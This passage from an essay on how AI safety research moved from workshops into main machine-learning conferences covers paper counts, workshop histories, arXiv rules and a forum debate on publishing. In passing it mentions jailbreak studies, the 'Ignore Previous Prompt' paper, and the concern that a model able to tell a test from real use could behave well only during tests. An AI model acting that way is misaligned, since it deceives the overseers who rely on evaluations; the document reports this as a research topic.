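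This paper appears in the conference programme as "Jailbreaking Language Models at Scale via Persona Modulation", while ML Anthology lists it under the preprint's title, with Shah and colleagues as authors and SoLaR as the venue. The researchers last revised the preprint on 24 November 2023, three weeks before the workshop, and no later venue has been found. Several of them worked at small AI companies and may not have needed another publication. For the second year in a row, co-author Javier Rando presented a timely attack at a NeurIPS workshop and then moved on to other work.

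The fourth paper took almost two years to reach a conference's proceedings. Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires, and by 2023 many researchers were giving these questionnaires to language models. In *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models*, Dorner, Sühr and colleagues (2023) asked whether the results were meaningful. Good questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted", to catch people who agree with everything. Language models often agreed with both. People's answers also fall into five groups, which psychologists treat as the main dimensions of personality. The models' answers did not, even when the researchers told the models to imitate different kinds of people. A model's "extraversion" score may therefore not measure extraversion.

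By the time the researchers revised the preprint in June 2024, they had put Tom Sühr's name first and changed the title to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). In November 2025 Sühr and colleagues published it in the proceedings of EAAMO, an ACM conference on fairness and access in algorithms. The proceedings are archival, but the conference is much smaller than NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. As with Skalse and Abate's paper, someone searching for the workshop title would miss the published version.

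Meanwhile, the same four people had worked with Olawale Salaudeen of MIT to extend the poster's argument from one kind of questionnaire to human tests in general. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using human tests, including intelligence tests, on AI and design new ones.

In all four cases the researchers had most of their results by the time of the workshop. "Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs", by Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans, is a better example of a workshop paper that grew. It measured what models know about themselves. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test, so developers want to know which models can tell the difference. The workshop version tested whether models understood how they could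 influence the world, and whether they could recognise which stage of training or use a text came from. Only the most capable models did better than guessing.

A larger team then expanded the benchmark to seven categories and more than 13,000 questions. They published it as "Me, Myself, and AI" in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024, whose papers also appear in the conference's proceedings. That track's deadline was in June 2024, so they had about six months after SoLaR to do the extra work. Presenting an early version may have helped them find collaborators or avoid mistakes, though they might well have built the larger benchmark anyway.

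### Other workshops on language models

SoLaR was one of several workshops with overlapping subjects. The Responsible Language Models workshop (ReLM) took place at AAAI in February 2024, two months after the first SoLaR. It covered bias, privacy, security, transparency and hallucination. Its organisers focused more on problems in existing products than on the loss of control over future systems.

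Their awards suggest that they interpreted "responsible" broadly. *Spotlight Talks* lists the winner as a paper by Stepan Tytarenko and Mohammad Ruhul Amin on getting language models to work on new tasks without retraining them. It would have fitted a workshop on almost any aspect of language models. Stewart Slocum and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were runners-up with a paper on safety. Hadfield-Menell had also co-written the SoLaR paper on disagreement, and five people who wrote another ReLM spotlight had presented related work on images and language at SoLaR. Many authors probably chose between workshops more by date and location than by name.

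ICLR's workshop on Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models, held in Vienna on 11 May 2024, focused more on computer security, with topics such as hidden triggers, leaks of private data and copyright. It competed for a place with proposals on every other subject. The number of rooms limited how many workshops could be accepted, as it would in 2026, and the workshop chairs at ICLR (2024) relied first on reviewers' rankings. They also tried to include organisers from different regions, institutions and career stages.

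Safe Generative AI met at NeurIPS on the same weekend as the second SoLaR and covered systems that generate images and scientific data as well as text. Building Trust in Language Models and Applications followed at ICLR in Singapore in April 2025, with more emphasis on companies putting models into products. By then an author with a paper on jailbreaks could find a suitable workshop every few months, and no longer had to wait a year for the next one after a rejection from a workshop or a main track.

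TrustNLP was a workshop at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Its organisers, like SoLaR's, thought that researchers should study related problems together. ACL's *workshop TrustNLP* (2023) gives fairness and privacy as an example. To check whether a system treats groups equally, developers may need to know which group each user belongs to, but users may prefer not to tell them.

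TrustNLP, unlike SoLaR, had formal proceedings. ACL publishes many of its workshops' papers in the same online archive as its main-conference papers. Researchers in language processing list these workshop papers as publications, although they value them less than main-conference papers. A TrustNLP author could therefore end up with a short paper in the permanent record but, as with the CEUR-WS volumes, a main track might then refuse the same work.

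## 2024 to 2026: safety papers enter the main tracks

While workshops on language models multiplied, main-track reviewers also began to accept safety papers in large numbers. In 2022, the ML Safety Workshop accepted more than a hundred papers, and the main tracks of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published a total of 48 on safety. In 2026, ICLR and ICML published 999 safety papers before that year's NeurIPS took place.

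The main-track figures come from the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset that its makers describe in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026). They built it because they wanted an overview of the field and could not find an existing count.

### Counting the papers

The tracker covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from advanced or misaligned systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The tracker's makers then sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects and scored each paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it.

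| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| All years | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold from 2019 to 2026. Part of this rise came from the growth of the conferences, which accepted about 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019. The rest came from safety's share of them, which rose about 25-fold:

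999 / 9 = (11,979 / 2,701) × (8.34% / 0.333%) ≈ 4.44 × 25.0 ≈ 111

If safety had kept its 2019 share, ICLR and ICML would have published about 40 safety papers in 2026. The 111-fold figure compares three conferences in 2019 with two in 2026, so the full-year rise will be larger. The missing conference affects the share less, because all three have had similar shares.

The 2019 count of nine papers is an unreliable baseline, though. If the language model missed another nine that year, the true rise was about 55-fold. The rise since 2022 is a more reliable measure. The number of safety papers has grown about 21-fold since then, because the conferences accepted 2.4 times as many papers overall and the share about safety was 8.7 times as large. That share rose most in 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%, and has risen by about two percentage points a year since.

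### What the main tracks took

| Subject | Papers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | How models work inside |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to behave as people want |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking models to find their weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | Filters, refusals and other protections |
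| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising work that people can't easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Testing whether models could help to cause serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching models for signs of trouble |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Risks from AI systems that interact |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Models that mislead people or hide their goals |
| Agent foundations | 27 | The theory of goal-directed agents |
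| Policy and governance | 26 | Laws, standards and institutions |
| Control | 9 | Limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | How AI and its risks may develop |
| Model organisms | 5 | Models given a dangerous flaw on purpose, for study |
| Biorisk | 3 | AI and biological threats |
| AI welfare | 2 | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally |

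The four largest subjects account for 73% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022 and had also dominated SafeML in 2019. Interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Interpretability had an advantage over most of the list because ICLR's calls for papers already had a separate line for interpreting what models learn, with no mention of safety. Authors could present their work as the science of neural networks, and reviewers could judge it that way. Alignment training had a different advantage, since companies use it to make chatbots follow instructions. Some of those 457 papers probably have as much to do with improving a product as with preventing harm, and the totals include papers regardless of their centrality score.

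Control, model organisms and AI welfare have 16 papers between them, or 0.7% of the total. These subjects are fairly new, and some people working on them publish reports or blog posts and may never submit to a conference. The tracker also lists each paper under only one subject. A paper that trains a model to deceive people, for example, could be listed under deception or model organisms, so more than five papers probably use model organisms.

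Policy papers are a clearer example of work the main tracks rarely accept. The main tracks published 26 in eight years, while the SoLaR workshop accepted four in 2023 alone. SoLaR also took up deception quickly, accepting about nine papers on it and related subjects in 2024. The three conferences have published only 34 papers on scheming and deception since 2019, although that category is somewhat narrower than the group of SoLaR papers.

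### How far to trust the numbers

The tracker excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its makers acknowledge are a large part of safety research. The omission doesn't matter for their stated purpose of measuring how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, but it means the tracker can't show what fraction of safety research still appears only at workshops.

The tracker's definition of safety is also narrower than the ML Safety Workshop's. It would probably class Kuhn and colleagues' workshop paper under truthfulness and reliability, and might well count the workshop paper on scaling formulas as general capabilities. The gap in 2022 between the workshop's hundred-odd papers and the main tracks' 48 is therefore partly due to different definitions of safety.

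*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives no error rate for its classifier, and even a small one would matter in the early years. If the model wrongly labelled one in a thousand ordinary papers as safety, that would add about three papers in 2019, a third of the total, but only about 11 to the 999 in 2026. The researchers revised their instructions to the model until its choices fitted their criteria, and they published its reasoning for every paper, so sceptics can check individual decisions.

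A change in vocabulary is harder to correct for. Authors who trained an agent from human feedback in 2019 might have described the work only as reinforcement learning. After ChatGPT, authors with a similar paper had good reason to put "alignment" in the abstract. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts would then record more safety research even if the experiments had hardly changed. This may account for some of the growth in alignment training. It does not explain the growth in jailbreak research well, because that research required chatbots that had been given rules.

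The makers also wanted to score papers for their relevance to existential risk, but they left the score out because they found that language models judged this badly and that even people could disagree. A narrow improvement to a chatbot's filter therefore counts the same as a test of whether a model would resist being shut down.

### Safety on the conferences' lists

Machine learning conferences listed safety as a subject in their calls for papers well before they published much work on it. In 2019 NeurIPS listed fairness, accountability and transparency under applications. By 2020 it had a heading for the social aspects of machine learning, which included AI safety as its own entry. ICLR included safety among its "societal considerations" in the call for its 2021 conference. ICML had added safety to its list by 2026 at the latest.

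Safety papers made up 0.7% of accepted papers in both 2020 and 2021, so listing safety in the call for papers evidently wasn't enough to bring them in. The wording of the calls also changed very little when safety papers became more common. ICLR invited work on fairness, safety, privacy, interpretability and explainability in its 2023 call, which closed two months before ChatGPT came out. The 2024 and 2025 calls used the same shorter version of that line. None of the three mentioned alignment, but safety's share of main-track papers still roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

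The lists may still have helped a little. An author who sees safety on one knows the subject is in scope and can point to the list if a reviewer doubts it. But "societal considerations" is an odd category for a proof about reward functions, and an author might reasonably have submitted it under reinforcement learning instead.

New tracks made a more practical difference to papers that didn't fit the usual format. In 2021 NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks, which later published an enlarged version of the situational awareness benchmark from SoLaR. ICML began a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page has separate calls for position papers and for evaluations and datasets.

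In 2025, ICML published accepted position papers in its archival conference proceedings. Suggested topics included the regulation of machine learning, open and closed models, and monitoring systems after release. Ezell and Loeb's 2023 SoLaR paper had proposed a US agency to do this monitoring. Two years later, they could have submitted a version of it to ICML, though it would have had to meet a higher standard of review.

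Position papers can't explain much of the rise in the tracker's totals, since only 34 of its 2,328 papers are on policy, governance, strategy or forecasting. The similar shares across conferences are also evidence against any explanation that depends on one conference's rules.

### Workshops, ChatGPT and outside authors

The organisers of the ML Safety Workshop wanted more machine learning researchers to work on safety, and within two years many more did. But ChatGPT came out just before the workshop met, so the timing of the increase doesn't distinguish the effect of the workshops from that of ChatGPT.

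The conference calendar doesn't help distinguish the two explanations either. Submissions to ICLR 2023 closed before both events, and submissions to ICML 2023 closed eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Only NeurIPS, with its May deadline, left researchers time for a substantial new project that year. By 2024 all three conferences were receiving work that people had begun after December 2022, and safety's share jumped that year, as both explanations predict.

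ChatGPT is the better explanation for the size of the jump. It changed what the whole field studies, as the keywords on ICLR papers show. The most common keywords in 2021 were "deep learning" and "reinforcement learning", according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2021 Venue Overview*. In its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, the top keyword is "large language models", with 1,053 papers. Once researchers had a chatbot to use, they could try to break its rules or train it to behave better, and they could become interested in doing so without having heard of a safety workshop. Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards together make up 40% of the tracker's safety papers.

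ChatGPT is only part of the explanation. Researchers who moved to language models could have worked only on making them faster or more accurate, and most did. Interpretability, the largest subject, didn't depend on chatbots, since Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small before ChatGPT existed. Something else also steered part of the field towards safety. Workshops could have been one influence, along with public worry about AI and with jobs at companies that had to keep their products from misbehaving.

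The tracker has some evidence on who the new authors were. Its makers searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. They found such backing for five of the nine safety papers in 2019 (56%) and 150 of 954 in 2026 (16%). The 2026 total excludes 45 papers whose text they could not retrieve because the titles had changed before publication. The makers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

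The number of papers backed by safety organisations rose 30-fold. Papers whose authors had no detected link to a safety organisation or funder rose from 4 to 804, about 200-fold, and account for roughly 85% of the total increase.

The same search gives some idea of which organisations matter most. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation on the list. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind 42, though the list's makers warn that they credited Mila more generously than the companies. Google DeepMind is listed as an affiliation on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored some of the early workshops, is thanked in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder.

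Other data also suggest that large, general institutions produce much of the research. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which were all already strong in AI, as the three biggest producers of safety-related articles. That ranking isn't limited to main-track papers, so it supports the point only indirectly.

Hendrycks and his fellow organisers were trying to recruit outsiders, so successful workshops would have led to an influx of them. If the workshops had instead mainly helped people at safety organisations improve their papers, they could explain only a small part of the rise. The tracker can't be used to distinguish a doctoral student who became interested at a workshop from one who read about jailbreaks in the news.

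A better test would use the names on OpenReview to count how many of the 999 papers' outside authors had presented at a safety workshop before first submitting a safety paper to a main track. Even a high number would not prove that the workshops had changed anyone's plans, because people who choose to attend one are already more interested in safety than their colleagues.

All five papers traced from the 2022 and 2023 workshops to ICLR's main track were already under review there when the workshops met, so they are weak evidence in the workshops' favor.

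Reviewers may also have become friendlier to safety papers, perhaps because workshops had made the subject familiar. The tracker covers only accepted papers, so it has no acceptance rate for safety. But even if reviewers had accepted only 10% of safety submissions in 2019 and 30% in 2026, that change would only have tripled safety's share of accepted papers. The remaining rise, of more than eightfold, could come only from safety papers making up a larger share of submissions.

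The workshops probably contributed modestly to the rise. They gave some researchers an early audience and may have influenced which problems newcomers chose. Most of the growth is easier to explain by the arrival of widely used language models and of many authors from outside the small group that organised the early workshops.

### Many workshops instead of one

Workshops grew over the same years, mostly because conferences found more room for them.

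| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2022 | 45 | 19 | 42% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |

In 2022 ICLR had a single day for workshops, and its chairs tried to avoid accepting several on very similar topics. Sui, Alquier and colleagues explain in *Workshops at ICLR 2025* that the number of workshops doubled in 2025 because they ran for two days. The organisers of the 40 workshops expected 3,685 submissions, or about 92 each. The expansion added a lot of space for short papers on every subject, including safety.

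None of the 40 workshops had "safety" in its title, but there were workshops on building trust in language models, alignment between people and AI, hallucination, verification, and watermarks that identify machine-made content. A title can make a workshop seem more or less related to safety than it is. For instance, the second ICLR workshop on representational alignment, held that year, was about whether different minds and machines represent the world in similar ways, which is only loosely connected to making AI pursue the right goals.

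ICLR again had room for 40 workshops in 2026, and its summary of their topics included alignment (ICLR, 2026). ICLR said researchers at a workshop on lifelong agents would discuss how systems that keep learning after release can stay in line with human values. Another workshop was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, a prospect that has worried safety researchers for decades.

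ICML's selection was the most competitive. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) describe cutting 247 proposals to about 70 and then to 44 without outside reviewers. They compared proposals on similar topics side by side and admit that some of the final choices reflected their own taste. At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in the title, and they accepted only a handful of these. A proposal for a workshop on agent safety was therefore competing in the most crowded topic area.

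ICML's chairs had advised organisers that AI safety was too broad a topic to make a proposal stand out. The accepted list fits that advice, with workshops on mechanistic interpretability, technical research for AI governance, the safety and security of agents, and "pluralistic" alignment (serving people whose values differ), but none on safety as a whole.

The NeurIPS programme is the largest of the three, with 48 workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Judging by their titles, at least eleven are close to the subjects of the 2022 workshop:

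| Subject | Workshops at NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents | Agents in the Wild (Sydney); Who Verifies the Agents? (Sydney); Interpreting Agent Behavior (Sydney) |
| Security | Foundations of Language Model Security (Paris) |
| Evaluation | Trustworthy AI Evaluation (Sydney); Can We Trust the Judge? (Atlanta); Evaluation of Interactive Agents (Atlanta) |
| Interpretability | Interpretability as a Science (Sydney); Interpretability for Discovery (Atlanta) |
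| Alignment and trust | Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems (Sydney); Trustworthy AI for Good (Paris) |

Only two of the 102 workshops have the word "safety" in their full titles. One is Agents in the Wild, which is in its third edition, and the other is about child safety. NeurIPS also barred anyone from being an organiser on more than two proposals, which makes it harder for a small group to run much of the programme.

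Most papers from the 2022 workshop would have an obvious venue in 2026. Perez and Ribeiro could submit their attacks on GPT-3 to the security workshop in Paris, and Parrish and colleagues might try one of the workshops on evaluation. Skalse and Abate's philosophical paper on goals that no reward can express would be harder to place. Control, model organisms and AI welfare are nearly absent from the main tracks and have no workshop of their own on the NeurIPS list, though broader workshops could still accept papers on them.

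Authors had to choose a workshop quickly because NeurIPS announced the list on 10 August, 19 days before the suggested submission date. The workshops are due to meet from 11 to 13 December 2026. In 2022 a one-day online workshop on ML safety covered attacks, interpretability and debate, but a researcher who wants to attend the 2026 workshops on agents, language model security and automated judges in person would have to travel to three continents in three days.

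## Whether workshop status held safety research back

Before main-track acceptances jumped in 2024, much of the research on AI safety appeared at workshops. This may have done harm, because workshop papers count for less when their authors apply for jobs or doctorates, get a lighter review and are not included in the proceedings. However, workshops on every subject have the same rules, authors can still publish elsewhere, and many people read machine learning papers as preprints anyway. Both arguments can be right, because a widely read paper can still do little for its author's job application.

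### Careers

Institutions distinguish between workshop and main-track papers, as the Munich Center for Machine Learning did in its 2026 list. The distinction has a practical effect at ICLR, which limits researchers without a major publication to one submission in 2027. Workshop papers presumably don't lift the limit, so a newcomer with four of them would still be allowed only one submission, unless a published co-author joined the paper.

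Commenters on *Publish or perish*, a 2023 forum post about whether safety researchers should write for academics, made stronger claims about careers. One wrote that not publishing "disqualifies you from jobs, from funding, from conferences", an opinion about people who publish only on blogs and forums. Another made the milder claim that early-career researchers struggle to be taken seriously without a record that outsiders can assess, especially if they have no doctorate. A workshop paper is a modest record of that kind.

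A fair test would send hiring or admissions committees two CVs that differ only in whether one paper appeared in a main track or at a workshop. The workshop version would probably do worse. But few authors get to choose between a main-track paper and a workshop paper. A student who has one promising experiment in August can write a workshop paper or have nothing to show until the next main-track decision, so the workshop paper is a gain. It does harm only if writing it delays the full paper or if the student never writes the full paper.

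Newcomers have good reason to want a publication on their CVs. Applications to MATS, the mentoring programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. MATS led 48 of the main-track safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker, so newcomers can evidently get into main tracks. That figure leaves out the programme's workshop papers and unpublished projects. To show whether a workshop paper helps a newcomer, MATS would have to list each participant's main-track papers, workshop papers and unpublished projects, and follow the participants for a few years.

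### Lighter review

Main-track papers get a more elaborate review than workshop papers, but the review isn't always very good. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that the main conferences sometimes accept and even highlight flawed papers. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and submissions have grown much faster than the number of qualified reviewers.

A paper on data privacy won an award at ICML 2022. Nicholas Carlini, who co-organised the ML Safety Workshop later that year, replied with two colleagues that the paper's method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. They also found that its proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove, which ICML's reviewers had missed.

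This shows that main-track review is unreliable, but not that workshop review is any better. A main track can give a small field readers from outside it. According to Transformer, researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. An experienced language researcher might quickly spot the duplication, but reviewers at a specialist workshop may miss it because they have read the same blog posts as the author.

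A similar worry applies to research on scheming. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare it to studies of ape language fifty years ago, when people who badly wanted to find language read too much into what they saw. The group notes that a small, overlapping set of authors has written most of the papers reporting "rogue" AI behaviour, and that these authors already expect very powerful AI soon. They may be right, but their work needs sceptical reviewers more than most research does.

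Holding safety research back is probably the most serious drawback of relying on workshops, but it is hard to measure, and some of the complaints are about work that was never reviewed at all. For a researcher who would otherwise have written a forum post, even two anonymous workshop reviewers are an improvement.

### arXiv's rule on position papers

Workshop status had few formal consequences outside the conferences until 31 October 2025, when arXiv, the website where machine learning researchers post most of their preprints, changed its rules for computer science review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), both must now pass peer review and be accepted at a journal or conference before authors submit them.

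arXiv restricted review articles and position papers because of a flood of papers written with AI. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. 404 Media had to correct its first report, which made the ban sound much wider than it was. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, including those on technology's effects on society. The Decoder adds that the rule was not technically new. arXiv had never officially accepted review articles or position papers, but its moderators used to let some through.

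Workshop acceptance doesn't satisfy arXiv's rule. In a Hacker News discussion started by dw64 (2025), one commenter quoted arXiv's explanation that workshop review "generally does not meet the same standard of rigor" as traditional peer review. The commenter thought the reverse was true, because niche experts run the specialist workshops and their reviews are now usually much better than a conference's. Neither claim comes with data. But arXiv's moderators need a rule that they can apply quickly to thousands of papers, and they can't investigate every workshop's standards. Some workshops are careful and some accept nearly everything, so a blanket rule is unfair to the careful ones.

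The SoLaR workshop gives a rough idea of how many safety papers such a rule might affect. If arXiv had applied the rule in 2023 and treated all of the workshop's nontechnical papers as position papers, about one in seven of the accepted papers could not have gone on arXiv. The real share would probably have been lower, since some of the nontechnical papers might have counted as research on technology's social effects instead. The excluded papers could still have appeared on OpenReview or the workshop's own site, where fewer people would have come across them.

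The rule also reverses the usual order of publication for these authors. Most researchers post a preprint before peer review, but a team with a proposal for regulating AI must now have it accepted by a journal or conference, such as in ICML's track for position papers, before posting it on arXiv. Politicians may have turned to other issues by then.

arXiv's rule covers all of computer science, but it most affects fields whose researchers argue about policy, such as AI governance. It came too late to explain why safety papers were rare in main tracks before 2024. Non-archival status likewise applies equally to workshop papers on safety and on optimisation, but it matters more to whichever field has more of its work in workshops. To find out whether safety was unusual, someone would have to compare its ratio of workshop to main-track papers with that of other subjects, using one definition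 of each subject throughout.

Two later changes affect everyone who posts there. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. A student with a well-known supervisor can get an endorsement easily. It is harder for someone working alone, who might do well to look for an endorser at a workshop.

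The other change, a new limit on how often anyone may submit, took effect on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier and about 1,345 a day across all subjects. A preprint from an unknown author is easier to miss among so many, so reviewers' approval may be worth more now than it was in 2022.

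### Preprints and their readers

The best argument that workshop status did little harm is that papers can spread as preprints. "Ignore Previous Prompt" received hundreds of citations without reaching a main track. Adam Gleave, who attended the 2019 unconference and later founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. Conferences are also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, says even the fastest take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields.

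But Gleave was talking about big papers. A student's first paper may get little attention on Twitter, and people might find it through a conference acceptance or a poster instead. As an example of how much visibility can vary, Schaeffer and colleagues point to a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples. The critique appeared in *Distill*, a respected but much less prominent online journal, and has 2% as many citations as the original. Critiques usually get fewer citations than the papers they criticise, wherever they appear, so the venue explains only part of that gap.

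Preprints also have a drawback for authors who start at a workshop. Jagielski warns that people generally read a paper only once, so few will notice the improvements in later versions. He advises authors to post a paper when they are happy with it, not as soon as it is coherent. If an author posts a five-page version in time for a workshop, most of the paper's readers may therefore see only its weakest version. Some authors post early on purpose to claim an idea before anyone else does, which Jagielski calls "flag planting".

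The freedom to publish elsewhere has exceptions too. In its 2023 advice to workshop organisers, NeurIPS warned that some computer vision conferences treat a peer-reviewed workshop paper of more than four pages as a prior publication. It suggested that workshops accept papers of four pages or fewer, so that authors could later send a longer version to those conferences. SoLaR and TSRML both allowed longer papers, so a five-page workshop paper on image generators could have counted as a prior publication at those conferences.

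Forum posts are at a greater disadvantage than workshop papers. In *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, Waschke-Wischedag (2023) argues that researchers who publish only on their own websites or on forums lose many readers, because academics look for papers through databases such as Google Scholar. Google Scholar lists preprints, so this is a good reason to turn a forum post into a preprint, but not a reason to seek main-track acceptance for a workshop paper that already has one.

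### The "Publish or Perish" exchange

David Krueger published "Publish or Perish" in March 2023, nine months before the first SoLaR workshop, which he co-organised. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work. He wrote it for safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies, and retold a few of his conversations with them in stylised form.

Krueger had urged these researchers to write up their work properly and try to publish it at machine learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. He pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, and that the field was becoming more interested in safety. They then said they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger concluded that funders should pay only for work outsiders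 could follow. He also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to enter their area has to talk to them.

One commenter, who worked on alignment and neuroscience, doubted that conference papers were the answer. The commenter thought that, for some projects, getting a paper into a conference would halve the time left for research and for discussing it with other safety researchers, and that the harm would be greater if it changed which problems people chose. Conference papers also aren't always widely read. The commenter had sometimes read a neuroscience paper closely and then heard from its author that nobody else had, except collaborators and referees. A blog post in plain language takes far less time and might reach as many people.

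Another commenter replied that this was the wrong calculation, because publication is a public good and most of the benefit goes to people other than the author. Suppose that writing a proper paper takes the author six weeks and brings feedback worth two weeks of work, while ten other researchers each save a week by reading it. The author loses four weeks, but the field as a whole gains six. If only three researchers save a week, the field loses one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many outsiders would read and use these papers.

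The sceptic said they had reached far more neuroscientists through blogging and direct contact than they would have through journals. Their experience is weak evidence on this question, because the other commenter called them unusually proactive. This commenter thought that most people in the community would do well to engage with outsiders as much, but that doing so without peer-reviewed papers is in many ways harder than publishing. Someone with an academic background who worked in mainstream machine learning found research on LessWrong harder to understand than academic papers. Another person had shown forum posts to people in the field, who either assumed that an unknown author had been rejected for good reason or couldn't connect the argument to any code or mathematics.

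Krueger's suspicion about competition convinced fewer people. One commenter pointed out that anyone can follow a link and read a forum post. Another found it much more plausible that researchers exaggerate the cost of academic writing because it is boring and frustrating. Krueger answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. He thought these researchers were in effect avoiding competition, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly.

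Even so, the two sides nearly agreed about preprints. The sceptic thought that posting one without peer review was sometimes a great choice, and the commenter who defended publication recommended starting there. They still disagreed about whether conference review was worth the extra work. A workshop paper might have suited both of them, since it needs only a few pages and brings comments from strangers within about a month. It would also have given people who didn't know how to write machine learning papers a low-effort way to learn.

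### Rejected, never submitted or unfinished

A shortage of safety papers in the main tracks could mean that reviewers rejected them for their subject, that researchers never submitted them, or that the papers weren't finished. People often blame the conferences without asking which of these happened. The number of accepted papers doesn't settle it:

accepted papers = submitted papers × acceptance rate

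The main tracks published 48 safety papers in 2022. That could be 25% of 192 submissions, about the usual acceptance rate, or 10% of 480. In the first case, safety papers were accepted as often as other papers, but researchers submitted very few. In the second, they were accepted much less often, either because reviewers disliked the subject or because the papers weren't good enough.

A researcher would need the reviews to show that reviewers rejected papers for their subject. They could collect several years of safety papers from ICLR's public record and count how often reviewers complained about the topic or called the motivation speculative. They could then check whether safety papers did worse than others with similar scores for technical soundness. An experiment would be more convincing if half the reviewers got a paper that begins with the risk of extinction and the other half got the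 same paper with an introduction about reliability.

Krueger and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, have described attitudes that could have produced such rejections. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". Both are well placed to know about these attitudes, but reviewers who held them could still have accepted good safety papers.

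In 2016, NeurIPS accepted work on teaching machines their users' goals, and ICLR accepted "Aligning AI With Shared Human Values", which Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, for its 2021 conference. These acceptances show that there was no complete ban on safety papers, but reviewers may still have been biased against them. Such bias may also have changed how authors wrote without causing many rejections. An author who expects reviewers to scoff at the risk of extinction can describe an experiment motivated by that risk as research on reliability, and reviewers may then accept the paper without debating the risk.

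Reviewers may also object to the type of paper rather than its subject. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques of earlier research fare worse in main tracks, often because reviewers don't care about the work being criticized. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. One researcher they mention sent a critique to a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. The 2022 workshop paper showing that two-turn debate didn't help people would have faced a similar problem. The researchers might have blamed a rejection on hostility to safety when the reviewers were simply uninterested in a negative result.

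The evidence that researchers never submitted their work is more direct, because some of them have said so. The sceptical commenter had worked full-time on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it and had no immediate plans to write one. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Company staff can have a different reason. A former OpenAI employee said that a large internal review of papers, mostly about how they would look, influenced which projects people were willing to start.

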